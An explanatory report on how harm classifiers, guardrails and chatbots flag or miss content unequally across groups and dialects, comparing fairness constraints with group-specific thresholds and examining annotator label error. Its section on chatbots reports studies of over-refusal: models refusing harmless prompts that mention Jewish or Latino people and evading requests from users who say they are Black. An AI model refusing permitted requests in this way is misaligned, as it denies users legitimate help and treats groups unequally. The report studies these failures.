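# Reducing group disparities in harm classifiers: fairness constraints in training or group-specific thresholds afterwards

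## What are the two repairs, and which groups are they for?

A harm classifier scores how likely a text is to be harmful. Social media companies use these models to remove abuse, and other online services use them to catch signs of self-harm or attempts at misuse. All of them make mistakes, and one group can have far more of its harmless posts removed than another. Engineers have two main ways to narrow this gap. They can add a fairness constraint to the training objective, or they can train the model as usual and then set a different cut-off score for each group.

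*Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) reported that early classifiers trained on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages gave the harmless sentence "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high toxicity score. A website that removed everything above a moderate score would have removed it. Suppose the same filter also allows a post that tells a Muslim neighbour, in tidy prose with no slurs, to go back where he came from.

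Wrongful flagging harms the person who wrote the post, and missed abuse harms the people it attacks. Baldini, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Your fairness may vary*, liken wrongful flagging to censorship and think it is worst when it reduces the presence of minority voices; missed abuse, they write, can leave people feeling threatened or disrespected. Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Multi-Group Target Detection in Online Discussion*, treat protection from abuse as a benefit that moderation distributes, so a filter that misses more of the abuse aimed at one group gives that group less than its fair share. With a self-harm filter, the person harmed by a missed message is usually its writer, who needed help.

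Wrongful removal is common. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) put the share of mistaken removals in December 2024 at one to two in ten, when the company was removing millions of items a day. For the third quarter of 2025, Social Media Today quotes Meta as saying that more than 90% of removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct, and that less than 0.1% of all content was wrongly removed. These third-quarter figures are compatible because the first two are shares of removed posts and the last is a share of all posts. All of the figures are averages across all groups of users.

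### Scores, thresholds and a worked example

The filter flags every text that scores above a threshold. "Positive" means harmful, so a false positive is a harmless text that the filter flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags, and the detection rate (many papers write "true positive rate") is the share of harmful texts that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. The base rate of a group is the share of its texts that are harmful. Scores are calibrated when they match frequencies, so that about 80% of texts with a score of 0.8 are harmful.

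The table below uses invented counts for 1,000 posts that mention a minority group and 1,000 that mention no group. To keep the arithmetic simple, the model gives only two scores, 0.8 and 0.05. The threshold is 0.5 for all posts.

| | Posts that mention the group | Other posts |
|---|---|---|
| Score 0.8, flagged | 160 harmful, 40 harmless | 32 harmful, 8 harmless |
| Score 0.05, not flagged | 40 harmful, 760 harmless | 48 harmful, 912 harmless |
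| Base rate | 20% | 8% |
| False positive rate | 40 of 800 = 5% | 8 of 920 = 0.9% |
| Detection rate | 160 of 200 = 80% | 32 of 80 = 40% |

The scores are perfectly calibrated in both columns, but the filter flags harmless posts almost six times as often when they mention the group, and catches harmful posts twice as often when they do. The model makes no error specific to the group. More of the posts that mention the group score 0.8 because more of them are harmful, and a fifth of posts with that score are harmless whether or not they mention the group.

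Differences in base rate of this size are ordinary in toxicity data. In the large set of online comments that Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, released, annotators marked 8% of all comments as toxic, but 28% of those that refer to homosexual people. A newer dataset, *ModelCitizens* (2025), has toxic shares running from 33% for posts about Jewish people to 48% for posts about Black people. (Such figures depend heavily on how the researchers picked their posts, so they say little about the internet at large.)

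Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the general relation, in a paper about scores that predict reoffending. Write p for the base rate, and call the share of flagged texts that really are harmful the precision. Then

$$\text{false positive rate} = \frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{1-\text{precision}}{\text{precision}}\times\text{detection rate}.$$

In the table, the precision is 80% in both columns, and the formula gives 5% and 0.9%. Two groups with the same precision but different base rates cannot have both the same false positive rate and the same detection rate, unless the precision is perfect. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for scores without any threshold. Scores can be calibrated within each group and also have the same average in both groups, for harmless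 cases and for harmful ones, only when the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. Meeting these conditions even approximately requires data that come close to one of those two cases.

### Equalized odds, equal opportunity and a dispute

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, introduced the two fairness criteria that most of this literature uses. Let Y be the true answer (1 for harmful), Ŷ the filter's decision and A the group. Equalized odds requires

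$$\Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0, Y=y)=\Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1, Y=y)\quad\text{for } y=0 \text{ and } y=1.$$

The line for y = 0 requires equal false positive rates, and the line for y = 1 requires equal detection rates. Equal opportunity keeps only one of these requirements. Hardt and colleagues had lending in mind, where 1 is the good outcome, and wanted people who would repay to have the same chance of a loan. In a harm filter, 1 is the bad outcome. Copying their formula therefore gives equal detection rates, while copying their idea, that people who deserve the good outcome should get it equally often, gives equal false positive rates. Anyone who uses "equal opportunity" about a harm filter therefore has to name the rate. The two have already been confused in the literature. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) describes the criterion of Hardt and colleagues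 as equality of false positive rates.

A team can meet one version without meeting the other. It could equalise the detection rates in the table by flagging a random half of the 200 high-scoring posts that mention the group. Detection would fall to 40%, the same as for other posts. The false positive rate would fall to 2.5%, still nearly three times the rate for other posts, and 80 more harmful posts would stay up.

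Some writers reject equal error rates as a goal because of outcomes like this. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that fairness depends on whether everyone faces the same standard at the margin. Error rates average over cases far from the margin, so they mostly reflect how risk is spread within each group. Economists call this problem infra-marginality. Equalizing the rates then means treating some low-risk cases as high-risk, or the reverse. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) similarly argues, on philosophical grounds, that false positive rates can matter indirectly but that equal rates are not in themselves a measure of fairness.

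Calibration is a weak guarantee, though, as both works acknowledge. Corbett-Davies and Goel give the example of redlining, where a bank judges applicants by neighbourhood and ignores their own credit history. Its scores can be calibrated and still shut out people who would repay. The equivalent in the table would be a filter that gave every post mentioning the group a score of 0.2. Hardt and colleagues add an argument from incentives, which is that equal error rates move the burden of poor classification from the group to whoever runs the classifier, who can improve it.

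For toxicity filters, the argument for a single threshold has a more practical weakness, which is that it requires scores to mean the same thing for every group. Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, trained a small language model in the ordinary way on Borkan and colleagues' comment dataset and measured its calibration error, the average distance between the score and the observed frequency of toxicity. The error was 0.013 overall, 0.087 on comments mentioning white people and 0.144 on those mentioning Jewish people. The last figure rests on 83 comments, and small samples inflate this measure, but calibration was significantly worse for all eight identity groups than for comments that mention none of them. Some of the gap in error rates therefore comes from errors in the model's scores rather than from differences in base rates.

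### Ranking measures

Different websites use the same model with different thresholds, so many toxicity studies measure how well a model ranks texts and leave the threshold out. The usual measure is AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A coin flip gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1. Borkan and colleagues split it by group, calling everything outside the group the background:

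- Subgroup AUC ranks harmful against harmless texts when both mention the group.
- BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) ranks harmless texts that mention the group against harmful background texts. A low value warns of false positives for the group.
- BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) ranks harmful texts that mention the group against harmless background texts. A low value warns of missed harm.

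They tried these metrics on Perspective API, a public toxicity classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit, using sentences built from templates. For sentences with the word "homosexual", the first version had a subgroup AUC of 0.98, a BNSP AUC of 1.0 and a BPSN AUC of 0.43. Among sentences containing the word, the model separated abusive sentences from harmless ones well. But it scored all of them too high, so the harmless ones usually scored above real abuse from the rest of the test set. A later version raised the BPSN AUC to 0.91.

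A higher threshold for a group fixes the problem when the classifier ranks the group's texts correctly but scores them all too high. When subgroup AUC itself is low, harmful and harmless texts are mixed together in the ranking, and no threshold will separate them. Surana's model had this second problem on comments mentioning white people, where its subgroup AUC was 0.763, against 0.940 overall.

Unequal base rates alone can produce a low BPSN AUC beside a high BNSP AUC, the pattern Surana calls the signature of a model that treats identity words as signs of toxicity. The invented filter in the table has a BPSN AUC of 0.68 and a BNSP AUC of 0.90 (counting ties as half), even though it is perfectly calibrated in both columns. A low BPSN AUC therefore doesn't by itself show that a model treats identity words this way.

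### Authors, targets and dialect

So far, this report has sorted posts by the mentioned group, which is the group a post is about. The author group is the group the writer belongs to. The two are the same in "I am a gay man", but a post abusing Muslims mentions Muslims and was most likely written by someone who isn't Muslim.

The distinction between author groups and mentioned groups matters because the two errors harm different people. Wrongful flagging hurts authors, so equal false positive rates make most sense across author groups. Missed abuse hurts its targets, so equal detection rates make most sense across mentioned groups. Equalized odds over a single grouping applies both requirements to the same groups. The two kinds of group do overlap somewhat, as gay people presumably write a large share of the harmless posts about being gay.

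Nearly all the datasets record which groups a comment mentions rather than who wrote or read it. Dixon and colleagues defined bias by the content of comments because information on writers and readers is often unavailable. Borkan and colleagues had annotators mark which genders, religions or races were mentioned in 450,000 comments. Baldini and colleagues say that they know nothing about the people who wrote their texts. *ModelCitizens* still organises its posts by the group they target. A filter that meets equalized odds on any of these datasets may therefore still treat users from different groups differently.

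A test that sorts posts by the groups they mention can miss bias against a dialect. *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias* (2024) separates two findings from earlier research. Models misclassify mentions of a group as toxic, and they are also biased against African American English, partly because annotators are. A post in that dialect may be about football and mention no group at all, so a test based on mentions counts it as "background". Dialect is only a clue to the author's group, since not every Black author writes in African American English.

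*The Authors Matter* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2021) showed that an author's group can affect a classifier's decisions through writing style alone. In its training set of tweets, positive examples outnumbered negative ones four to one among white authors, and the ratio was reversed among non-white authors. The classes and groups were balanced overall, and race was not an input to the model. On the hate speech task, the false positive rate was 80% for white authors and 2% for non-white authors. The size of this gap means little, because the skew was deliberate and far larger than one would expect in practice.

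Demographic data on authors is hard to get. Huang, Xing and colleagues (2020), in *Multilingual Twitter Corpus and Baselines for Evaluating Demographic Bias*, estimated authors' race, age and gender from their profile photographs. They didn't infer these from the tweets, because any difference between the groups might then come from the words used to define them. This changed one result. Earlier work that inferred race from text had associated two slurs with Black authors, but in their hate speech data the slurs were more typical of white authors.

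### The repairs

Standard training minimises a model's average error without regard to groups. A training-time constraint changes that objective. The team measures the difference between groups during training, for instance in false positive rates, and either caps it at a set limit or adds it to the error as a penalty with a weight λ. A larger λ makes the gaps smaller but usually raises the average error somewhat. Ashktorab, Hoover and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness Evaluation in Text Classification*, call this sort of constrained optimisation the typical strategy for group fairness, and several software toolkits offer it. Gupta and colleagues use the penalty form for a related task, identifying which groups a post targets. They minimise the overall error plus λ times the squared differences between groups' errors. Because the constraint changes the model itself, the trained filter can run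 without data on anyone's group.

Group-specific thresholds are set after the model has been trained in the standard way, and they leave it unchanged. The team looks at the scores of labelled texts from each group and picks a threshold for each group so that the chosen rates match. Alabdulmohsin (2020), in *Fair Classification via Unconstrained Optimization*, proved that for a broad set of fairness criteria, the most accurate fair rule is a threshold for each group, with some random decisions for texts right at the threshold, provided the scores are the true probabilities. The rates don't have to match exactly. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) varies the permitted gap in steps of 0.01 to measure how much accuracy is lost as the gap narrows. The method takes little compute because the model isn't retrained. Its drawback is that the filter needs the group of every text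 when it classifies it, which may be impossible or unlawful.

A third option is to change the training data. Dixon and colleagues found the word "gay" in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of comments overall, and added 4,620 presumably harmless passages from Wikipedia articles to even out such imbalances. AUC rose from 0.952 to 0.960 on their identity templates and barely changed on ordinary comments. Adding the same number of random passages did not produce the gain. For mentioned groups, this approach is worth trying first. Liu and colleagues point out that it is harder for author groups, because new texts from authors of known background are expensive and there is no identity word to swap.

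All three repairs learn from labels and are evaluated against them. The label an annotator gave (the recorded label) can differ from the one that a correct application of the policy would give (the true label). Meta warns that the people who label its samples sometimes make mistakes, and Borkan and colleagues warn that their assumption of reliable labels fails in some uses. If such mistakes are more frequent for one group, or lean in one direction for that group (group-dependent label error), a filter's measured error rates can be equal across groups when its true error rates are not. The choice between a training-time constraint and group thresholds therefore depends on which closes more of the gap for a given loss of accuracy when the labels are right, and which does less damage when they are wrong about one group in particular.

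## Whom do current filters flag wrongly or fail to protect?

The earliest audits of harm classifiers looked for harmless text that scored too high, and Dixon and colleagues found it in comments with identity words such as "gay". In 2019 Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained classifiers on five sets of labelled tweets, and all of them predicted abuse more often in African American English than in standard American English. In 2021 Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes ran a widely used toxicity scorer on tweets by prominent drag queens in the United States, and many of the drag queens' accounts scored as more toxic than those of white nationalists.

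More recent audits also count the abuse that filters miss. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, argue that wrongful flags and missed abuse both occur because filters judge messages by their vocabulary, so they flag a reclaimed slur and pass a politely worded threat. If they are right, the same people should often suffer both errors, and making the filter stricter or more lenient for them would reduce one error but increase the other. The audits of 2025 and 2026 find that some groups do suffer both errors, while others suffer mainly one, and which one can vary by filter.

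### Commercial moderation services

Many websites use filters run by other companies. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five commercial services, from OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Jigsaw (the Perspective API), with about five million queries drawn from four datasets. The services often relied on identity words such as "black" to predict hate speech. They wrongly flagged counter-speech (replies that challenge hateful remarks), reclaimed slurs, and harmless content about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people. All five also let through implicit hate (which uses stereotypes, irony or coded language instead of slurs), especially when it was aimed at LGBTQIA+ people. OpenAI's and Amazon's services did slightly better than the others.

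The same services therefore wrongly flag harmless posts that mention LGBTQIA+ people and miss harmful ones. A separate threshold for these posts can't reduce both errors at once. Reducing both requires a model that is better at ranking the harmful posts above the harmless ones.

A 2021 test by Röttger and colleagues may help explain why the ranking fails. They gave two commercial services and two research models harmless sentences containing reclaimed slurs. The systems judged only about 18% to 40% of them correctly, and the commercial services did worst. All four handled harmless swearing almost perfectly. Sabadin and colleagues' explanation, which seems plausible, is that training data contain plenty of friendly swearing but few slurs used in solidarity.

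These tests sort texts by the group they mention. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) compares author groups, using toxic-bert, a popular open classifier, to score 10,000 tweets in African American English and 10,000 in standard American English. The average toxicity score was 0.28 for the first set and 0.15 for the second. At every threshold between the extremes, the classifier flagged more of the African American English tweets. Ghimire calls these flags false positives, which assumes that all 20,000 tweets were harmless. Nobody checked this, so the gap combines the classifier's errors with any real difference in how many tweets in each set were abusive.

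A pair of sentences from the same work avoids that problem because they differ by only one word. The classifier gave "That Christian guy is pointing a gun at that lady" a score of 0.68, and gave the same sentence with "Muslim" in place of "Christian" a score of 0.90. A website with a threshold of 0.7 would remove only the second sentence.

### Filters around language models

AI developers filter text at two further points. Pretraining filters remove text from the web data that a language model learns from. Guardrail models check users' messages to a finished chatbot and its replies. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) tested four pretraining filters and three guardrail models on sentences from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. It compared groups using 72,659 sentences that at least one pretraining filter had flagged.

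All three guardrails flagged mentions of transgender people more often than mentions of cisgender people. The rates were 38% versus 22% for Meta's Llama Guard, 48% versus 33% for MD-Judge, and 68% versus 44% for Alibaba's Qwen3Guard. They also flagged mentions of women more often than mentions of men, by 11 to 14 percentage points. The largest gap was for Central America, where Llama Guard flagged 96% of the sentences that mention it, versus 26% for other regions.

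These flag rates are hard to interpret because of how the sentences were chosen. One of the four pretraining filters flags any sentence that contains a word from a list of sexual words. It flagged 99% of the sentences about Central America but 46% of those about Western Europe, and 77% of the sentences about transgender people but 49% of those about cisgender people. The guardrails' decisions tend to match this filter's. Some of the gap between groups, perhaps most of it for Central America, may therefore come from what the sampled sentences were about.

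Filters also differed in which groups they flagged more often. A list of slurs flagged mentions of transgender people less often than mentions of cisgender people (3.5% versus 5.7%) because it omits the vocabulary associated with transgender people. Llama Guard and MD-Judge flagged mentions of non-binary people no more often than mentions of men.

Stranisci and colleagues also asked two linguistics students to review 500 of the sentences and say which they would remove from training data. The students would have kept 88.5% of those the pretraining filters flagged and 91.3% of those the guardrails flagged. This suggests a lot of over-flagging, but the percentages don't apply to ordinary web text because the sample deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed. They also cover all groups together, so they don't show how much false positive rates differ between groups.

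### Eleven languages

Sabadin and colleagues measured both errors using public test suites in eleven languages. Native-speaking experts wrote or checked the short test cases, which have known answers. Some cases are implicit hate, and others are harmless look-alikes, such as counter-speech that quotes a hateful remark. The table gives results for two guardrail models in four of the languages. AUC here measures how well a model ranks implicit hate above the look-alikes.

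| | Qwen3Guard 8B: look-alikes flagged | Implicit hate caught | AUC | PolyGuard: look-alikes flagged | Implicit hate caught | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26% | 91% | 0.84 | 61% | 99% | 0.87 |
| Spanish | 31% | 91% | 0.81 | 64% | 96% | 0.82 |
| Arabic | 29% | 37% | 0.59 | 69% | 84% | 0.59 |
| Hindi in Latin script | 20% | 23% | 0.54 | 57% | 60% | 0.54 |

Hindi has the lowest false positive rate of all eleven languages under both models, but the models also catch the least hate in Hindi. An auditor who checked only false positives would therefore wrongly conclude that Hindi speakers get the best treatment. With an AUC of 0.54, the models can barely tell hate in Hindi from harmless text that resembles it. The cases are clear enough to people, since individual native speakers reached a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful and on harmless cases) of 0.92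 in Hindi and 0.86 in Arabic.

Sabadin and colleagues report that PolyGuard flags more harmless look-alikes in Arabic than in any other language, and misses more hate in Arabic than in any other language except Hindi. The misses are well established, but the extra false positives could be due to chance, since some language always comes last. PolyGuard's false positive rates differ by 12.3 percentage points between the best and worst languages, and they calculate that sampling noise alone would produce a gap of about 12.6.

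Using a larger version of Qwen3Guard did not close the gap for Arabic and Hindi. The average AUC in the other nine languages rose from 0.65 with the small version to 0.81 with the larger one, but it rose only from 0.55 to 0.59 in Arabic and stayed at 0.54 in Hindi.

They also tested an older kind of filter, a multilingual toxicity classifier with a fixed threshold of 0.5. Its typical score for a harmless look-alike ranged from 0.03 in French to 0.83 in Portuguese, so the same threshold was lenient in French and strict in Portuguese. Setting a separate threshold for each language could even out such differences, but the filter would then work about equally badly in all of them, because its AUC was between 0.52 and 0.64 in every language.

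The look-alikes are hard by design, so false positive rates should be much lower on ordinary posts. The guardrail models were built to judge requests to chatbots, not to moderate hate speech. All three authors have ties to a company that develops harm detection systems, which gives them a commercial interest in arguing that current filters rely too much on words.

### Chatbots that refuse

Chatbots often refuse harmful requests themselves, without a separate filter. Refusing a harmless request is then equivalent to a false positive, and complying with a harmful one is a miss. Studies of chatbot refusals provide evidence about who gets which error, but they bear only indirectly on the choice between fairness constraints and group-specific thresholds, because a refusal normally comes without a score to set a threshold on.

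Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, filled 800 harmful templates, such as a request for a blog post arguing that some group doesn't deserve education, with the names of 41 groups and sent the resulting 32,800 prompts to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B. The models should have refused every prompt, so a low refusal rate means weak protection. Among religious groups, prompts targeting Jews and Muslims had the highest refusal rates in all the models, and Mexicans were always among the top three nationalities. Refusal rates were also high for transgender people, except in GPT-4o, where the differences by gender weren't statistically significant. The models refused least often when the target was American, Canadian, French, Taoist or heterosexual. By the standard of equal detection rates, these groups are treated worst, though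 few fairness audits set out to protect most of them.

*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) examines how 21 chatbots with publicly available weights respond to both harmless and harmful prompts. Llama 3.1 8B refused 16% of harmless prompts that mention Jewish people and 12% of those that mention Latino people, compared with 9% of all harmless prompts in the same dataset. A related model, Llama 3 8B, refused to respond to a user who said they were proud to be Jewish.

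Al Hasan and Biswas also conclude that chatbots protect disabled people less well than racial and religious groups. That would matter a great deal for filters tuned mainly on racism, but the evidence doesn't fully support it. The most striking figure comes from one small Indian model, Airavata, which complied with 9.0% of the hateful prompts about mental disability and 4.2% of hateful prompts overall. Llama 3.1 8B complied most often with prompts about women (0.20%) and Jewish people (0.19%). Differences that small depend on which model judges the responses. The two language models used as judges gave overall rates of harmful compliance of 0.11% and 1.12% for Llama 3.1 8B.

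Their firmer result is that models that refused more harmless requests were no better at refusing harmful ones. Across the 21 models, the correlation between the two errors was −0.03. A developer can therefore reduce wrongful refusals for one group without exposing it to more abuse, as long as the change makes the model better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones and not just more lenient.

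Refusals can also depend on what users reveal about themselves. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, asked two chatbots to complete fragments of Wikipedia sentences on gender, race, religion and politics. In some prompts the user stated an identity ("I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive"), and in others the instruction was in African American English or Singaporean English. Qwen 3 never refused. After adjusting for the difficulty of the prompts, they found that Google's Gemma 3 12B was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse a user who claimed to be Black than one who claimed to be white, and 1.8 points less likely to refuse a user who claimed to be Singaporean.

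"Refuse" is a strong word for most of what happened. Of the 1,743 responses that they counted as refusals, only 38 were outright. The rest were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt. Gemma evaded 630 times when the user claimed to be Black, out of roughly 2,200 attempts, and 116 times when the instruction was in African American English. Haq and Saldías put the drop down to the dialect, which in their view escapes safety training that reacts to explicit words. But a plain instruction in standard English with no stated identity produced 95 evasions, about the same number. For African American English at least, the simpler reading is that the stated identity caused the trouble and the dialect made little difference. (Singaporean English produced only 16.)

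### Misuse filters

Misuse filters try to stop people from using an AI system to produce harmful material. There is less research on how they treat different groups than there is on hate speech. The best recent evidence concerns image generators. In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) took 2,216 harmful and 2,400 harmless image prompts in standard American English and had a language model rewrite each one in five other varieties of English. They ran every version through three text filters: NSFW-T, an open classifier; LatentGuard, which compares a prompt with a set of harmful concepts; and OpenAI's Moderation API. Each cell below gives the detection rate, then the false positive rate.

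| | NSFW-T | LatentGuard | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American English | 72%, 16% | 37%, 4% | 30%, 0.2% |
| African American English | 88%, 32% | 52%, 8% | 27%, 0.1% |
| Chicano English | 76%, 44% | 45%, 3% | 28%, 0.2% |
| Singaporean English | 74%, 21% | 42%, 9% | 29%, 0.3% |
| Indian English | 69%, 16% | 35%, 1% | 30%, 0.2% |
| Jamaican English | 73%, 8% | 42%, 6% | 25%, 0.2% |

NSFW-T flags twice as many harmless prompts in African American English as in standard English, while OpenAI's filter catches fewer harmful prompts in African American English than in standard English. Raising the threshold for this dialect would reduce NSFW-T's false flags but make OpenAI's filter miss even more harmful prompts, so the right direction for a correction depends on the filter as well as the group.

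The table also helps to show when a threshold could work. In African American English, NSFW-T's detection rate and false positive rate both rise by about 16 percentage points. That is roughly what one would expect if the dialect pushed all scores up, and a higher threshold might undo much of it. In Chicano English the false positive rate rises by 28 points and the detection rate by less than 5. The filter has become worse at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones, and moving the threshold won't restore that ability. (Kim and colleagues describe LatentGuard as over-flagging harmful prompts in dialect. Flagging a harmful prompt is correct, however, so this is better detection, although for some dialects it comes with more false positives.)

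To test whether the filters were just reacting to unfamiliar spelling, Kim and colleagues added random typos to the standard prompts until the text was as far from the original as the dialect version was, measured by the similarity of their numerical representations. The typos changed NSFW-T's false positive rate by less than half a point. The quality of the rewriting is a bigger worry. No native speakers wrote or checked the dialect prompts, and the language model sometimes changed more than the grammar. In one case it replaced "exhausted" with "tired as hell", and a filter could react to the mild swearing.

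There is even less evidence on other languages. The same researchers ran OpenAI's filter on harmful prompts in German and Arabic. The detection rate fell from 32% in standard German to 24% in Bavarian, and from 28% in Modern Standard Arabic to 25% in Egyptian Arabic. The false positive rate hardly changed. Sabadin and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Deng and colleagues, which found that chatbots were about three times as likely to produce harmful content in languages with little training data, even when the user wasn't trying to get any. Sabadin and colleagues found no comparison across languages for the detection of grooming, coercion or scams.

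### Self-harm filters

The evidence on self-harm is the thinnest, and it comes from research classifiers and chatbots rather than filters in use. *Assessing Algorithmic Bias in Language-Based Depression Detection* (Junias, Kini and Chaspari, 2025) covers a related task, detecting depression from transcripts of clinical interviews. Its labels have the advantage of coming from a questionnaire the participants filled in, so they don't depend on how an annotator read the text.

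The weakness of the study by Junias and colleagues is its small sample, with only 186 people in the comparison by gender, 42 of whom had depression. A classifier built on a language model for mental health text had detection rates that differed by 14 percentage points between women and men. The rate was 25 points lower for African American participants than for white participants, and 71 points lower for Hispanic participants. But only three Hispanic participants had depression, so a single person changes that group's rate by 33 points. GPT-4o-mini, given one example in its prompt, did better and more evenly by gender, detecting 81% of the women with depression and 74% of the men, but differences by race remained. Junias and colleagues call their fairness measure equalized odds, but it compares only detection rates, so it would not reveal whether a filter raised far more false alarms for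 one group.

Earlier work reportedly found that models generally detect depression more accurately in English than in other languages. The likely reason is that English has far more training data.

The benchmark *HALF* (2025) comes closer to a real self-harm filter, because it uses social media posts and includes detecting suicide disclosures. A language model first removes clues to the writer's gender, age or country from each post. The testers then use a fixed template to insert each of 18 combinations of gender, ethnicity and age group. If the prediction changes, the stated identity must be responsible. This avoids the problem of small groups, but it leaves out differences in how people write about distress. Those differences probably matter more in practice, since few people state their ethnicity and age in a message about suicide. Haq and Saldías's results are a further reason for caution,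 because stating an identity and writing in a dialect had quite different effects on the same model.

Other tests measure fairness separately from detection. *TRUSTMH-BENCH* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) assessed twelve language models on mental health tasks, including recognising suicidal thoughts and other crises. Its fairness test varies race, gender, age, religion and socioeconomic status, but scores only the quality of the emotional support a model gives. A model could pass this test and still miss suicidal messages more often from one group than from another.

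## How much of a measured gap can labelling error create?

Annotators' mistakes about one group's posts can badly distort an audit of a filter. In the worked example below, annotators wrongly mark a tenth of one group's harmless posts as harmful. Depending on how the filter treats those posts, the audit either reports a false gap of more than 35 percentage points in detection rates or misses a real gap of 7.5 points in false positive rates.

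### Labels on African American English

The best-known evidence that annotators' mistakes depend on the group comes from *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019). They studied two widely used sets of tweets, of about 25,000 and 100,000, labelled by paid online workers. A statistical model estimated from the wording how likely each tweet was to be in African American English. In the smaller set, this estimate had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" but almost none with "hate speech". In the larger set, it had a correlation of 0.35 with "abusive".

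These correlations don't prove that the annotators were wrong. The researchers who built the smaller set began with a list of 1,000 hate speech terms, which may have selected different kinds of tweets from speakers of different dialects. Sap and colleagues assume that the average tweet is no more toxic in one dialect than in another, and acknowledge that they haven't tested this assumption.

Their experiment avoids the problem by giving three separate groups of workers the same 1,351 tweets to label, but different information. One group saw only the text, another also saw the likely dialect, and a third was told to consider the author's likely race. The table shows how often each group answered "yes" about tweets in African American English.

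| | Could offend anyone | Offends me |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Likely dialect given | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Likely race given | 30.1% | 18.0% |

All the declines are statistically significant except the one from 26.9% to 23.2%. The text didn't change, so the extra information must have changed the labels. Sabadin and colleagues conclude that part of the problem comes from the annotation rather than the tweets.

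It is harder to say how many of the original labels were wrong. If the workers who considered race were right, the workers who saw only the text wrongly said "yes" to about 12 in every 100 of these tweets, or roughly 18% of the tweets that didn't deserve a "yes". These figures may be too high, because three quarters of the workers were white, and people who have just read that an author is probably Black may hold back from saying "yes" for fear of seeming prejudiced.

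### Annotators' beliefs

Annotators can also miss abuse. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021), 641 Americans rated 15 posts and answered questions about their own attitudes. People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs tended to rate anti-Black posts as less racist (a correlation of −0.57).

The results for African American English were much weaker. Racist beliefs correlated at only 0.09 with rating these posts as racist and had no significant link with rating them as offensive. White and Black participants didn't differ significantly in how offensive they found the posts. This study included only five posts in the dialect, but the effects were also modest in a second study, in which 173 people rated 571 posts. Conservative annotators rated posts in the dialect as somewhat more offensive and more racist than liberal annotators did.

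So in this work, annotators' beliefs matter more for missing abuse of Black people than for wrongly flagging the way some Black people write. But annotators in both studies gave their personal impressions, and following a written policy might have narrowed the differences.

### Annotators from the group concerned

One way to look for labelling errors is to compare labels from members of the group a post mentions with labels from non-members. *ModelCitizens* did this with 828 annotators in the United States. Three members and three non-members judged whether each post would be toxic to the group, and the two panels disagreed on 27.5% of posts. Some of this disagreement is chance, because individual annotators agreed only moderately and any two panels of three will sometimes differ.

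The direction of the differences varied by group. In posts about women and about Black, Jewish and LGBTQ+ people, non-members more often saw harm where members saw none. In posts about Asian people, they more often missed harm that members saw. The two errors were roughly balanced for Latino, Mexican and Muslim people. A single correction for "outsider bias" would therefore make the labels worse for some groups.

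Members of a group have an obvious advantage in judging what would be toxic to that group, but they don't always agree with each other. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, asked Black people, LGBTQIA+ people and women to judge posts containing slurs that some members of their own communities have reclaimed. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement ranged from 0.06 to 0.21, depending on the slur. The study had only 21 completed sets of annotations. Its participants were untrained and didn't know who wrote the posts, which makes a reclaimed slur hard to judge. Even so, such low agreement is a reason not to treat one member's answer as the true label.

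In *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025) examine whether models make the same mistakes as outsiders. They collected emotion labels for 875 tweets from Los Angeles. For tweets with many features of African American English, they counted only the labels of three African American annotators fluent in the dialect. Measured this way, a popular emotion classifier wrongly detected anger in 60% of the non-angry tweets in the dialect and 25% of the other non-angry tweets. Profanity typical of the dialect influenced the models and the outside annotators more than it influenced the fluent annotators.

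Outsiders' labelling mistakes could explain the models' errors on disgust better than their errors on anger. Outsiders marked more disgust in the dialect than the fluent annotators did, and three of the four best models wrongly predicted it there at more than twice the usual rate. But the fluent annotators marked anger more often than outsiders did, so the models can't simply have learned to over-predict anger from outsiders' labels. The task was also to classify emotion rather than toxicity, and most tweets in the dialect had labels from only two fluent annotators.

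### Mistakes and real disagreement

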